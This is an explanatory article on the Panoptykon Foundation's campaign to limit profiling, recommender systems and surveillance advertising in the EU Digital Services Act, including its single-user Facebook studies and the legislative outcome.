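# Panoptykon Foundation and the Digital Services Act: its campaign on recommender systems and surveillance advertising, 2020–2022

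## What did Panoptykon ask the EU to put in the Digital Services Act?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on the duties of online platforms. It requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content, give reasons when they remove posts, and disclose how they choose the advertisements and posts each user sees. The strictest duties fall on very large online platforms (VLOPs), which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. While the EU institutions were writing the law, between 2020 and 2022, the Panoptykon Foundation, a small Polish digital rights organisation, campaigned for limits on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. It wanted the DSA to restrain two things platforms use profiling for, recommender systems and surveillance advertising. Recommender systems are software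 that selects and orders the posts, videos or results a user sees. Surveillance advertising is advertising that companies aim at people by tracking and profiling them.

### Panoptykon and the companies it faced

Katarzyna Szymielewicz, a lawyer by training, co-founded Panoptykon in 2009. She still leads its European advocacy as president, according to Henning in *No change has happened, absolutely none*. The foundation works on surveillance by both states and companies. According to the European AI Fund's *Interview with Katarzyna Szymielewicz from Panoptykon*, it monitors legislation in Poland and Brussels, goes to court and runs educational projects. From 2012 to 2020 Szymielewicz was also vice-president of European Digital Rights (EDRi), the network through which Panoptykon did much of its work on the DSA. Two other lawyers shared that work. Karolina Iwańska wrote the August 2021 programme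 and later moved to another organisation. Dorota Głowacka lobbied the Polish government and the negotiators in Brussels until the last week of talks.

In Panoptykon Foundation's 2022 press release *Trzy najważniejsze rzeczy, które zmieni DSA* ("The three most important things the DSA will change"), Głowacka put the foundation's yearly budget at under 1.5 million złoty, about €320,000. Technology companies had spent almost €30 million on lobbying in the EU in 2021 alone. If anything, the comparison overstates what Panoptykon could spend on lobbying, because its budget also had to cover court cases and everything else it did in Poland. A later staff list, Panoptykon Foundation's *Our team*, has ten names, including the office manager's.

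### Engagement, inference and delivery

Szymielewicz objects to what the dominant platforms rank for, not to ranking itself. In *Grantee Spotlight*, she writes that people would be lost on the internet without filters. A platform funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay, because it can show them more advertisements and collect more data. So the company records what each user clicks, watches, likes and lingers on. It uses this record for engagement-based ranking, in which software predicts how likely the user is to react to each available post and puts the most likely ones at the top. The user's reactions then go into the next round of predictions.

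Its weak point is that it treats a reaction as a preference. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Szymielewicz (2026) borrows an analogy from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington. A party guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host takes this as a sign to refill it, although the guest had been hoping to eat better. Outrage and sensational headlines also draw quick reactions, so they rank high whether or not people value them afterwards. In an open letter of September 2021, Panoptykon Foundation (2021) and its allies attributed 70% of views on YouTube and 95% on TikTok to recommendations.

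It is harder to say how much of the resulting harm comes from the ranking. Panoptykon wrote in 2021 of growing evidence, but Szymielewicz later told the European AI Fund that proper risk assessments would show where platform design causes or worsens harm and where the harm comes from "natural patterns in human behaviour". Outsiders could not yet separate the two, which is one reason access to the platforms' data was so prominent among Panoptykon's demands.

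Platforms also use the same record of behaviour to infer traits that the user never stated. These inferred data may concern health, addictions, money trouble, a pregnancy, a divorce or political leanings. Most never appear in the profile that a user can open and edit, but the system uses them to better predict what the person will click on. Both wrong and right guesses can do damage. In draft guidelines, the EDPB (2025), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, raised similar concerns about the accuracy and transparency of inferences in recommender systems.

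An advertiser targets an audience, such as people aged 25 to 45 in Kraków, and the platform then decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. This second step, called delivery, favours the people the platform expects to respond as the advertiser wants. An employer can therefore target men and women equally and still reach mostly men. This may happen because men responded more often in the past, or because greater demand from advertisers makes women more expensive to reach. The Panoptykon Foundation letter cited research showing that Facebook's delivery algorithm skewed who saw job and housing advertisements even after Facebook had banned discriminatory targeting of them. Panoptykon also ran its own studies of Facebook's advertising system.

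### From consultation to regulation

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, consulted the public for 14 weeks. The consultation closed on 8 September 2020, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Commission published its draft on 15 December 2020. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then had to agree on a text. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2021), the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) led the work in Parliament, with the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose as rapporteur, the member who steers a law through. In July 2021 the civil liberties committee (LIBE) adopted an advisory opinion that backed default protection from tracking and profiling, both for advertising and for recommendations. Parltrack's *Activities of Clare DALY related to 2020/0361(COD)* names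 Patrick Breyer as the opinion's author.

IMCO planned to vote on 8 November 2021, and the full Parliament in December. The Council settled its own position on 25 November. The plenary vote slipped to 20 January 2022. The European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022) records that members adopted their amendments that day and sent the text to negotiations with the Council and the Commission. These closed talks, known as trilogues, ended with a deal on 23 April 2022 after a final session of 16 hours. Digital Policy Alert lists Parliament's final vote on 5 July, the Council's approval on 4 October, entry into force on 16 November 2022, and application from 17 February 2024.

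Article numbers changed during the legislative process, and campaign documents from 2021 use the old ones. The table matches the article numbers in the Commission's draft with those in the final text from the Council of the EU (2022).

| Subject | Draft article | Final article |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive interface design | none (13a in Parliament's version) | 25 |
| Information shown with each advertisement | 24 | 26 |
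| Recommender systems | 29 | 27 (online platforms), 38 (VLOPs only) |
| Risk assessment by VLOPs | 26 | 34 |
| Independent audit of VLOPs | 28 | 37 |
| Public repository of advertisements | 30 | 39 |
| Access to platform data | 31 | 40 |

### The consultation response of 2020

Panoptykon's ideas predated the draft. In 2019 Szymielewicz published a manifesto for putting users back in control of their experience online. On 9 September 2020, the day after the consultation closed, Panoptykon Foundation (2020) summarised what it had told the Commission. It argued that large platforms serve advertisers before users, and that they pool behavioural data from several services and search it for correlations that reveal things people have never knowingly disclosed, including their IQ and illnesses. It added that platforms decide what users see, through targeting and personalisation, and what they don't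 see, through content moderation. Panoptykon attributed what the Commission called the companies' "gatekeeper power" to their control over both.

The EU already had a data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was an obvious objection to new legislation. Panoptykon conceded that many of the abuses were mistreatment of personal data, and that enforcing the GDPR ought in theory to stop them. But targeting also relies on statistical correlations, which the GDPR does not classify as personal data. A rule such as "people who watch these videos at night tend to answer loan advertisements" describes a population, so no individual can ask to see it or have it erased. This argument is weaker once a platform applies the rule to a particular account, because the prediction is then about an identifiable person.

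Panoptykon made three groups of recommendations. On transparency, it wanted high standards for every platform that moderates, ranks or targets, with one set of disclosures for individual users and another for the public, including researchers and watchdogs. On control, it wanted default protections and detailed settings that covered the algorithms as well as personal data. Finally, it wanted a minimum standard of interoperability, so that outside software could exchange data with a platform and work with it. People could then manage their data and set the parameters of their feeds with tools independent of the platform's interface and business interests.

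### What the Commission's draft left out

The December 2020 draft disappointed Panoptykon. Iwańska gave the foundation's assessment in a guest article published by EDRi on 2 August 2021, *Can the EU Digital Services Act contest the power of Big Tech's algorithms?* In her view, the Commission had mostly given a legal basis to tools platforms already offered, such as public ad libraries and "why am I seeing this" boxes. It had set no limits on invasive profiling or on the data companies could use to target advertisements and recommend content.

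Article 29 required VLOPs to offer at least one recommender option without profiling, but users had to select it themselves. The Commission had also not proposed a ban on dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to push or trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. A platform could therefore comply and still nudge users back to the profiled feed.

On advertising, Panoptykon complained that the disclosure rules covered the advertiser's targeting but left out the platform's delivery. That is a fair reading of Article 30, which required the public repository to show which groups an advertisement was *intended* for. It is less certain for Article 24, which required platforms to give each user "meaningful information about the main parameters used to determine the recipient". A regulator could have read those words to include delivery, but Panoptykon wanted the requirement to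 be explicit.

Iwańska was more positive about the risk rules, which she called promising. VLOPs would have to assess the systemic risks of their services every year. But Article 26 listed only four areas of fundamental rights: private and family life, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child. Article 31 opened platform data only to regulators and researchers affiliated with academic institutions. Users gained no way to challenge the logic of the algorithms.

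### Three demands in August 2021

By the time the article appeared, IMCO had published more than 2,200 amendments on 1,313 pages. Panoptykon had drafted some amendments of its own for members to file, and Iwańska described the effort as largely successful. The success was modest, since a filed amendment still needs a majority to pass. Her programme had three parts.

Panoptykon's most radical demand was default protection, a total ban on using inferences about people to target advertisements or curate content. Users who wanted personalisation could provide their own data, such as a list of subjects or liked pages. For everyone else the setting would be "no personal data", and companies could not use dark patterns to change their minds. Iwańska argued that a ban covering only sensitive data would fail because algorithms find other data that stand in for it. The wider ban would have greatly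 disrupted the platforms, whose feeds rely on observed behaviour, and the article includes no test of how well a feed works on declared interests alone. Panoptykon also supported amendments to prohibit behavioural advertising outright but doubted that they would win a majority, so as a fallback it suggested allowing personalised advertisements that used only data people had provided directly.

Panoptykon assumed that companies would put their business interests first when they assessed themselves. To hold them accountable, it wanted an independent audit of each assessment, followed by approval from a regulator with the power to order changes to specific parameters or signals in an algorithm. It wanted researchers, civil society organisations and journalists to be able to read the assessments. It also wanted vetted outsiders to see every signal a system relies on and every metric it optimises,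 and to be able to run tests on it. Research at the time depended on the platforms' goodwill, and Iwańska wrote that this ended when the findings threatened their business.

To give users more agency, Panoptykon asked that the biggest platforms let people choose a third-party recommender, a ranking service run by someone other than the platform. In 2020 it had treated interoperability as a general technical standard, but it now applied the idea specifically to recommenders. A Polish start-up or a media organisation, for example, could compete for users' trust by offering a feed that favoured more valuable content over whatever held attention longest.

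### Six requests in September 2021

On 22 September 2021 Panoptykon and 33 other organisations, among them Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sent IMCO's members an open letter with six requests:

1. Platforms should tell users what goal an algorithm optimises for (watch time on YouTube, for instance), which key parameters it relies on, how these influence what appears, and how a user's behaviour affects recommendations and ad targeting.
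2. Journalists and watchdog groups should get the data access that Article 31 gave to regulators and academics, with safeguards for privacy.
3. Independent bodies, either public or vetted by the regulator, should audit the platforms' risk assessments, and these should cover all fundamental rights.
4. By default, platforms should use no personal data for recommendations or advertising. People should be able to manage consent through an interface independent of the platform, and the law should ban dark patterns.
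5. Platforms should have to let users modify the goals and parameters of their recommender systems, with profiling off until a user turns it on.
6. Users should be able to choose a third-party recommender, and the platform would have to guarantee interoperability with it.

Most of these demands were more specific versions of earlier ones. Panoptykon had asked for "high standards" of transparency in 2020, and it now listed items that a regulator could check. It had also asked for detailed settings, and it now wanted platforms to be required to make their own recommenders adjustable. Article 29 of the draft required an option without profiling but left any other options to the company. The ban on dark patterns and the audit of risk assessments are not in the 2020 summary and were added to the programme in 2021.

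The audit request also built on the draft, in which Article 28 already required each VLOP to pay for a yearly independent audit covering the risk assessment, among other duties. The signatories added that the auditor should be a public body or one that the regulator had vetted. In August Panoptykon had gone further, calling for regulators to approve the assessments and order changes to particular signals.

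The signatories now made a fuller economic argument for third-party recommenders. Platforms both host posts and decide their order, and the letter proposed separating the two functions, much as rival telephone companies sell services over the same network. Each platform would still host its content, while others, also subject to the GDPR, competed to rank it. The signatories expected this competition to make the platforms more responsive to criticism.

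The coalition asked for weaker limits on inferred data than Panoptykon had in August. The Panoptykon Foundation letter contains a long passage on the dangers of inference, but its requests include neither the total ban on using inferences nor a ban on behavioural advertising. The coalition instead asked for protection by default, which would still let a platform build a profile from inferred traits once a user had agreed. The signatories gave no reason for the weaker request. A default may have been easier for 34 organisations to agree on and for IMCO to accept.

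## What did Panoptykon's studies of Facebook show?

Panoptykon published three studies of Facebook, in 2020, 2021 and 2023. In the first, it examined how Polish parties advertised on the platform before elections. In the other two, it followed the account of one woman who tried to use Facebook's settings to see less about illness. The 2021 study contributed the most to the DSA campaign, although it covered only her account.

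### Political advertisements in 2019

In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The scandal drew attention to microtargeting, in which a campaign divides voters into small groups and sends each group a message matched to its traits. Panoptykon (2020) worked with the ePaństwo Foundation and the analytics company Sotrender to investigate whether Polish parties did this, and published the results as *Who (really) targets you?* The partners ran a pilot during the European elections of May 2019 and the main study before the parliamentary election of 13 October.

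The researchers had two sources of data. Facebook's Ad Library, a public archive, held 17,673 advertisements that parties and candidates had run since 1 August, at a total cost of about €967,000. The archive gave the age, gender and region of the people who saw each one, but not the audience the advertiser had asked for. To learn about that, the researchers relied on WhoTargetsMe, a browser extension that copies every advertisement a user sees, together with Facebook's explanation of why the user saw it. More than 6,200 volunteers installed it and collected 90,506 advertisements, of which only 523 were political. The volunteers were not representative of Polish voters either, so Panoptykon treated this part of the evidence as qualitative.

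The researchers found little microtargeting by the parties. Only 1.8% of the parties' advertisements were aimed at both a particular gender and a particular age group, and no party was found to make contradictory promises to different audiences. In the volunteers' sample, Law and Justice, which won the election, relied on demographics and language. Its main rival, Civic Coalition, made more use of Facebook's data. About 36% of its advertisements went to "lookalikes", people Facebook predicts are similar to an audience the advertiser already has, and a third targeted people by their interests. The parties may have done more microtargeting that the researchers could not see. The Left gave the electoral commission a Facebook invoice listing a campaign called "Tumour - Poland", and Panoptykon suspected that the name described the audience.

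Panoptykon also concluded that Facebook's own role "could have been significant". About two-thirds of the advertisements from the two leading parties cost less than 100 złoty (€25) each. An advertisement with such a small budget reaches only a small part of a broad audience, and Facebook chooses which part. For example, advertisements about issues that matter to elderly people went to all age groups, but Panoptykon estimated that elderly people were more likely to see them. The foundation attributed this to how Facebook delivered the advertisements. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because Facebook disclosed neither the full targeting criteria nor how it chose among the people who met them.

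Facebook's explanations did little to help users understand why they saw an ad. During the May pilot, a pregnant woman saw a political advertisement about prenatal care and clicked "Why am I seeing this ad?". The only reason Facebook gave was her interest in medicine. At the time, it showed users just one of the advertiser's criteria, the one with the largest potential audience. Facebook expanded the explanations in late 2019. Panoptykon found the new ones clearer but still incomplete, because they did not show which of the users' actions had led Facebook to match them to the advertiser's criteria.

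### Joanna's advertisements in 2021

The election study had shown little about how Facebook delivers advertisements, so Panoptykon next studied delivery from a user's side. It began the project in February 2021, according to *Platforms’ algorithms and recommender systems are dangerous for democracy*, an account by Civitates, which had also paid for the election study. A woman whom Panoptykon calls Joanna, not her real name, had come to the foundation because her Facebook feed was full of advertisements about serious illness. She had a toddler, one of her parents had died of cancer, and the advertisements worsened her anxiety about health.

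Piotr Sapieżyński, a research scientist at Northeastern University, helped Panoptykon analyse more than 2,000 advertisements from Joanna's feed over two months. About one in five concerned health, according to Panoptykon's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021), and many of these featured terminally ill children or mentioned fertility problems. Facebook had also assigned her 21 health-related interests, including "oncology", "genetic disorder" and "spinal muscular atrophy". Panoptykon thought Facebook had most likely inferred these from her activity on and off the platform. Joanna used her right under the GDPR to ask which data the interests and advertisements were based on, but by October 2021 she had received no meaningful answer.

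Advertisers used labels of this kind. The Markup's *How Big Pharma Finds Sick Users on Facebook* (2021) reported that the maker of Syprine, a drug for a rare genetic condition, had aimed ads for it at users with an interest in "genetic disorder". A Facebook spokesman told The Markup that the company based interest categories on activity, such as the pages people like, and not on medical history. This is consistent with Panoptykon's account, since someone who follows a cancer charity after a parent's death can get the same label as a patient.

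Panoptykon then tested Facebook's ad controls. Joanna first asked Facebook to show her fewer advertisements about parenting. Their share of her feed fell and then rose again, and Facebook added "Parenting" and "Childcare" to the interests advertisers could use to reach her.

She also disabled her health-related interests. Advertisements aimed at her through those interests stopped, but Facebook inferred new interests, including "Intensive Care Unit", "Preventative Healthcare" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". Neither change seems to have affected how often she saw advertisements about prenatal and infant health, which Panoptykon considered the most problematic.

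Sapieżyński's slide presentation *Individual and Societal Effects of Ad Delivery Algorithms* gives combined figures for parenting, adult health and infant health. These subjects made up 38% of Joanna's advertisements at the start, 22% a week after she disabled all the relevant interests, and 35% after a month. About four-fifths of the drop was therefore reversed within weeks.

His slides also suggest why. They show a charity's appeal for a child with leukaemia, with two versions of Facebook's explanation of why the ad was shown. In the first, the charity wanted to reach women in Poland with an interest in neoplasm and leukaemia. In the second, which comes after the results for the disabled interests, the only criteria are "female" and "Poland". With criteria that broad, who sees the ad depends almost entirely on how Facebook delivers it. This fits Panoptykon's interpretation that the settings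 restricted what advertisers could ask for but did not affect Facebook's own predictions.

Facebook told the *Financial Times*, which covered the study, that it warns people "removing interests or hiding topics will not stop every related ad". This doesn't really answer the complaint. A few remaining advertisements would have been consistent with the warning, but Joanna ended up with almost as many as before. *Bad Ads* (2025), a report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, quotes the reply and reprints Panoptykon's graph of the results.

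Panoptykon's summary, that "users are unable to get rid of disturbing content", generalises from one account. The controls failed for that user, so they did not work for everyone, but one case can't show how many other users had the same experience.

The cause of the failure is also less certain than the failure itself. With 2,000 advertisements in two months, or roughly 230 a week, a fall of 16 percentage points would be unlikely to be random noise if each advertisement were independent of the others, but they are not, because a single large campaign can shift the total when it starts or ends. Panoptykon had no matching account with unchanged settings for comparison. Joanna may also have kept giving Facebook new signals, for instance by stopping to read the advertisements that upset her. Advertisers' campaigns are a less likely explanation for the new interests, since Facebook assigned those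 itself.

The evidence of harm is Joanna's own testimony. She told the *Financial Times*, "I wouldn't say Facebook caused my health-related anxiety," but she felt the company exploited it and made it worse.

### How campaigners used the 2021 study

Panoptykon published the study on 28 September 2021, six days after the open letter to IMCO, and used the result to argue for two of the letter's requests, protection by default and independent interfaces. The study supports the first request better than the second. If a platform keeps making predictions whatever the user switches off, more settings of the same kind are unlikely to help. But nobody in the study had tried an independent interface, so its benefits were still unproven.

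By early October, Panoptykon said 50 organisations were behind the letter. Głowacka told Civitates that the letter had asked for less than the foundation wanted because she considered a ban on using inferred data for advertising impossible to win at that point.

Other campaigners took up the case. On 5 January 2022, two weeks before the plenary vote, Amnesty International's *Tracking-based advertising* (2022) urged members of Parliament to adopt stricter wording on advertising than IMCO had approved. It cited the case of a young mother, worried about her toddler's health, whom Facebook had shown advertisements that fuelled her anxiety. Panoptykon had written that such advertisements "may exploit" mental vulnerabilities. Amnesty dropped the "may" and presented the exploitation as an established finding about Facebook's delivery algorithms. The briefing listed the case alongside several studies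 of discriminatory delivery, which used far more data, and did not mention that the case concerned one account.

It is hard to tell how much influence the study had. Civitates, which funded it, says it contributed to the Commission's November 2021 proposal on political advertising, which distinguished targeting from optimisation (delivery). But Civitates cites nothing from the Commission as evidence, and the proposal came only about two months after the study was published. Panoptykon had already drawn the same distinction in its 2020 report, which, unlike the later study, was about political advertising. If Panoptykon did influence the proposal, the 2020 report may deserve more of the credit.

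### Suggested posts in 2023

Joanna later noticed the same subjects in posts that Facebook labelled "suggested for you". These were not advertisements, so her advertising settings did not cover them. Panoptykon and Sapieżyński studied her feed again in June and July 2023. According to Panoptykon's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023) ("Worried about your health?"), 1,416 of the more than 2,500 suggested posts (56%) dealt with subjects she had described as toxic, an average of 27 a day. One of these posts was about a 29-year-old whose back pain turned out to be a symptom of inoperable lung cancer.

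This time they tested the option to hide a post and see fewer like it. Joanna chose it for every post about death or illness for a week, then stopped and waited. According to Open Rights Group, the number of unwanted posts fell for the first few days and then rose above its starting level. Joanna said she sometimes saw a dozen or more posts in a week about the same accident or murder.

Sapieżyński's explanation is that hiding a post also counts as engagement. Joanna had told Facebook what she did not want, but her activity still resembled that of people who read such posts, so the system kept showing them to her. The study did not test this explanation. Testing it would have required at least a second period or account in which Joanna scrolled past the posts without hiding them, and preferably access to the ranking signals.

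Data from another app also show people engaging with content they do not want. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a paper on reducing unwanted recommendations, analyzes KuaiRand, a dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Some videos in the dataset had long watch times even though users had explicitly marked them as unwanted.

The 2023 study has the same basic weakness as the previous one, in that it covered a single user with no comparison. Joanna herself had also defined which subjects counted as toxic. The study came just before the DSA's duties for the largest platforms took effect in late August 2023. Szymielewicz pointed out that the law did not oblige platforms to offer such a button, but argued that if they did, it should work.

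### Larger tests of platform controls

*Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) came closest to repeating the 2021 experiment on many people. The researchers recruited 201 Facebook users and collected advertisements from their feeds in three rounds, about a week apart. One group had young children, and the other had dieted and was interested in fitness. A random half of each group was told to mark "See less" for parenting or for body weight control. The rest changed nothing, which provided the comparison that Panoptykon lacked. The "See less" setting did not significantly reduce the number of advertisements on either subject, and it worked less well for some people whose age and gender matched the subject.

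Only 46 people used the control for parenting and 28 for weight, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also sent participants who had seen no relevant advertisements to advertisers' websites, to imitate continued browsing on the subject. They argued that this should not weaken a working control, but it would have given Meta, Facebook's parent company, new reasons to show such advertisements.

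In the first round, 62 of the 110 parents saw no advertisements about parenting, and 79 of the 91 people in the other group saw none about weight. Joanna's heavy exposure was therefore probably not typical, although her advertisements were about other subjects. The failure of Facebook's controls seems to have been more widespread than heavy exposure to distressing advertisements.

Castleman and Korolova suspect that Meta's move to automated targeting is the cause. Advertisers can now let Meta's software find an audience without naming any interests, so a setting that blocks interests has little effect when they do. Meta introduced these automated audiences in 2022, too late to explain Joanna's results, but those results suggest the same gap between how advertisers target ads and how Meta delivers them.

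Researchers have since extended this kind of testing to TikTok. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) presents a way to audit the controls in TikTok's mobile app with sock puppets, accounts that researchers operate to imitate users. Most earlier audits had used the web version. One of the controls, "Not Interested", had drawn complaints much like Joanna's. The paper cautions that even when an audit detects a change, it may be smaller than users expect. Joanna's first week in 2021 is a good example, because the drop was measurable but more than a fifth of her advertisements were still about the subjects she had tried to switch off.

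The official audits under the DSA have applied a less demanding test. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines how auditors checked whether users could choose and change their recommender options. At Facebook and Instagram, the accounting firm EY inspected the service and confirmed that the function was available and easy to reach. Its reports on the two platforms are nearly identical. The option to hide a post, which Joanna used for a week in 2023, would pass such an inspection.

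## How far did the law restrict surveillance advertising and dark patterns?

Panoptykon wanted the DSA to ban behavioural advertising, or at least to stop companies from using traits they had inferred about people. The final law does neither. It stops online platforms from using sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, to target advertisements, and from profiling children for advertising. It also prohibits manipulative interfaces, with a large exception.

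### The problem of proxies

The GDPR gives stronger protection to "special categories" of data, such as health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and ethnic origin. Excluding only these data from advertising was the obvious compromise between a full ban and mere disclosure. Iwańska objected that ordinary data can correlate with sensitive traits and so serve as proxies for them.

A platform that deletes the label "cancer patient" from its advertising system can still show advertisements for cancer treatment to many of the same people, because its delivery software predicts who will click. People who click on these advertisements may also read certain pages, join certain groups or use their phones at night, and the software learns to use those signals in its predictions, even though nobody has recorded that anyone is ill. *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines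 3/2025*, by Zard, Goga and colleagues, describes how software could similarly use location data to reach people who visit places of worship, and cursor movements to reach people with a neurological condition.

Panoptykon's fallback, which allowed only data people had provided themselves, avoided this problem. A regulator could check compliance fairly easily, since it would not have to work out what each signal might reveal. But the rule would also have banned harmless guesses, such as that someone who watches cycling videos might want a pump.

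### The campaign from 2020 to 2022

Panoptykon first made the economic case for reform in *To Track or Not to Track* (November 2020), which Iwańska wrote during a Mozilla fellowship. The paper argued that the EU could reform online advertising without bankrupting publishers. It recommended contextual advertising, which companies match to the page being viewed rather than to a profile of the viewer. It also accepted targeting based on "shallow behavioural insights" that a publisher collected itself and users could control. Panoptykon's 2021 position on platforms was stricter and ruled out inferences entirely.

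The report described a vicious circle. Data protection authorities in 17 EU jurisdictions were examining the industry, but without a clear signal that excessive tracking was illegal, few publishers adopted the alternatives. As a result, there was little evidence that the alternatives were profitable. Panoptykon wanted two laws to break the circle. A planned ePrivacy regulation would prohibit tracking across websites, and the DSA package would limit the data platforms could gather, so that they did not capture the advertising budgets that other companies lost. The EU never adopted the ePrivacy regulation, so limits on tracking depended more on the DSA than Panoptykon had intended.

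In Parliament, the Tracking-Free Ads Coalition pushed for a ban. Nineteen members from four political groups, from the liberals to the left, founded it in January 2021. When the European consumer organisation BEUC joined that September, the coalition had 20 members of Parliament and 44 supporting organisations (BEUC, 2021). The clearest link to Panoptykon is EDRi, the network the foundation worked through, which Tracking-free Ads Coalition's *Broad support for strictly regulating tracking ads* names as a supporter. Neither announcement mentions Panoptykon itself, so it is uncertain whether the foundation ever joined in its own name.

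On 13 January 2022, a week before the plenary vote, Panoptykon (2022) publicised a joint statement in which businesses and campaigners asked for a ban on surveillance advertising, especially the use of inferred data. The signatories included the search engines DuckDuckGo and StartPage, the email service Tutanota, the analytics company Piwik PRO and Kobler, which sells contextual advertising. Their signatures showed that some European companies could do business without tracking. But these companies sell privacy or alternatives to tracking, so they stood to gain from a ban and were hardly typical of the small firms both sides claimed to speak for.

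By March the campaign was defending a more modest position. Panoptykon and 71 other organisations urged the member states to accept Parliament's ban on dark patterns and its exclusion of sensitive data from ad targeting, in EDRi, Civil Liberties Union for Europe and Amnesty International's letter *Civil society call for a Digital Services Act that benefits people* (2022). Panoptykon was now supporting the kind of rule that Iwańska had expected to fail. This made tactical sense, because Parliament had already rejected a full ban and the Council was unlikely to revive it. The letter cited the 2021 study of Joanna's advertisements as evidence that tracking exploits people's vulnerabilities. It also cited sources on the benefits of contextual advertising, including a guide by IAB Europe, the advertising industry's trade body and one of the main opponents of Parliament's text.

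### The case against restrictions

IAB Europe (2022) argued that the GDPR already regulated the use of personal data in advertising and that Parliament's amendments would undermine it. It objected specifically to the rules on consent. One amendment would have stopped a website from asking for consent if the user had already refused through a browser or operating system setting. IAB Europe said this would strengthen the dominant companies at the expense of small publishers. That worry is reasonable, because Google and Apple control the main mobile operating systems and the most popular browsers. Other amendments required services to give people who refused tracking the same access as other users. IAB Europe expected this to create "free riders", visitors who would use the content without generating the income to pay for it.

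ZPP, an association of Polish entrepreneurs and employers, made a broader argument in its *Memorandum ws. Digital Services Act* (2021). It welcomed the Commission's transparency rules but called the changes under discussion in Parliament radical. It predicted that these changes would endanger free online content, hurt European companies and creators, and deprive small firms of a way to control their advertising costs. It also predicted that consumers would get more irrelevant advertising, which it compared to spam. The memorandum has no figures for any of these effects.

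Some in the Commission shared this worry. Margrethe Vestager, its executive vice-president for digital policy, said a ban on tracking ads could "make life difficult" for small and medium-sized enterprises, according to Panoptykon. Věra Jourová, another commissioner, feared that it could destroy the existing online advertising system.

During the trilogues, industry lobbyists also asked for the rule on minors to apply only when a platform knew that a user was a minor, since checking everyone's age would mean collecting more data. They wanted any ban on dark patterns to cover only designs that materially distort users' behaviour. The final text is close to both requests, but this doesn't show that the lobbyists wrote it, because "materially distort" was already a standard phrase in EU consumer law.

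### Publishers' income and small firms' costs

The economic dispute depended on how revenue from contextual advertising would compare with revenue from tracking if a whole market switched, and neither side had properly made that comparison. Panoptykon cited the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which reported that publishers in the Netherlands and Norway earned 1.5 to 4 times as much from contextual advertising. These were individual publishers, and most of their rivals still used tracking, so the result might not hold if every publisher switched.

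Panoptykon also pointed out that intermediaries took between 35% and 70% of what advertisers spent. *The Guardian* had found in 2016 that in some cases only 30 pence of each pound reached the publisher. This is good evidence that the existing system served publishers badly. But a ban on tracking would not necessarily have returned the money to them, because publishers can sell contextual advertisements through intermediaries too. The statement also cited the 5.6 billion fake accounts that Facebook removed in a year, but this is weak evidence of wasted advertising unless we know how many advertisements those accounts saw.

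The claims about small firms are weaker still. Panoptykon argued that a ban would mainly affect a few dominant American platforms. But small firms buy advertising from those platforms, and a shop that sells climbing shoes may well have to pay more to reach climbers without profiling. The March letter cited Amnesty research in which small businesses in France and Germany wanted stricter rules for the platforms. Their opinions are relevant, but they are not evidence of what a ban would have cost them.

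Later evidence has supported Panoptykon's criticism of the online advertising market more than its predictions about advertising without tracking. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the market harms advertisers and publishers as well as citizens, and that advertisers and publishers still lack the information to decide where to spend their money or to keep it away from fraud and disinformation. According to Dachwitz's *Eine verpasste Chance* (2026) ("A missed opportunity"), the study attributes part of the harm to advertisers' and publishers' dependence on middlemen such as Google and Meta. None of this shows that publishers would earn more without tracking, or that small firms would pay no more.

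Contextual advertising is also less benign than its supporters suggested. Zard, who also contributed to the Commission's study, and colleagues report that advertisers can reach people with sensitive traits through the content they watch. A seller of health supplements can place advertisements on YouTube videos called "Coping with depression", and a political campaign can choose channels for Christian, Muslim or Jewish audiences. Earlier research by some of the same group showed that advertisers can reach children this way. Because the advertiser processes no personal data, the DSA's limits on profiling may not apply.

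A purely contextual advertisement still differs from surveillance advertising because it does not follow the viewer to the next website, but the difference is smaller on a social network. A newspaper reader chooses an article, whereas a recommender system chooses most of the posts in a feed, often using a profile of the user. If Facebook had matched advertisements to the posts it suggested to Joanna in 2023, she would probably have seen many advertisements about illness.

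### From Parliament's votes to the final law

On 19 January 2022, Members of Parliament voted on amendments stricter than the Commission's draft, and they learned the results the next day. Meyer (2022) reported in *European lawmakers vote to ban online advertising based on sensitive information* that they rejected a ban on all targeted advertising but overwhelmingly approved limits on the use of sensitive data and on targeting minors. They also strongly backed a ban on dark patterns in requests for consent. The vote to prohibit "tracking walls", which shut out people who refuse tracking, was much closer, passing by 329 votes to 303, with 60 abstentions.

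| Subject | Commission's draft (2020) | Parliament's position (January 2022) | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertising in general | Disclosure only | Disclosure, no full ban | Disclosure only |
| Adults' sensitive data | No limit | No techniques that "process, reveal or infer" it | No advertising based on profiling with it (Article 26(3)) |
| Minors' personal data | No limit | No targeting with it | No advertising based on profiling with it, if the platform is reasonably certain of the user's age group (Article 28(2)) |
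| Access for people who refuse tracking | No rule | Fair and reasonable access | No rule |
| Dark patterns | No rule | Ban, including in consent requests | Ban, except where the GDPR or consumer law applies (Article 25) |

The words "reveal or infer" mattered for the proxy problem. EDRi's *The EU Parliament takes strong stance against surveillance ads* (2022) described the amendment as covering targeting and amplification techniques that disclosed or guessed a sensitive trait, as well as those that started from one. Article 26(3) instead prohibits advertising "based on profiling" that uses special categories of data as the GDPR defines them. How much protection was lost depends on how broadly one reads the GDPR's definition.

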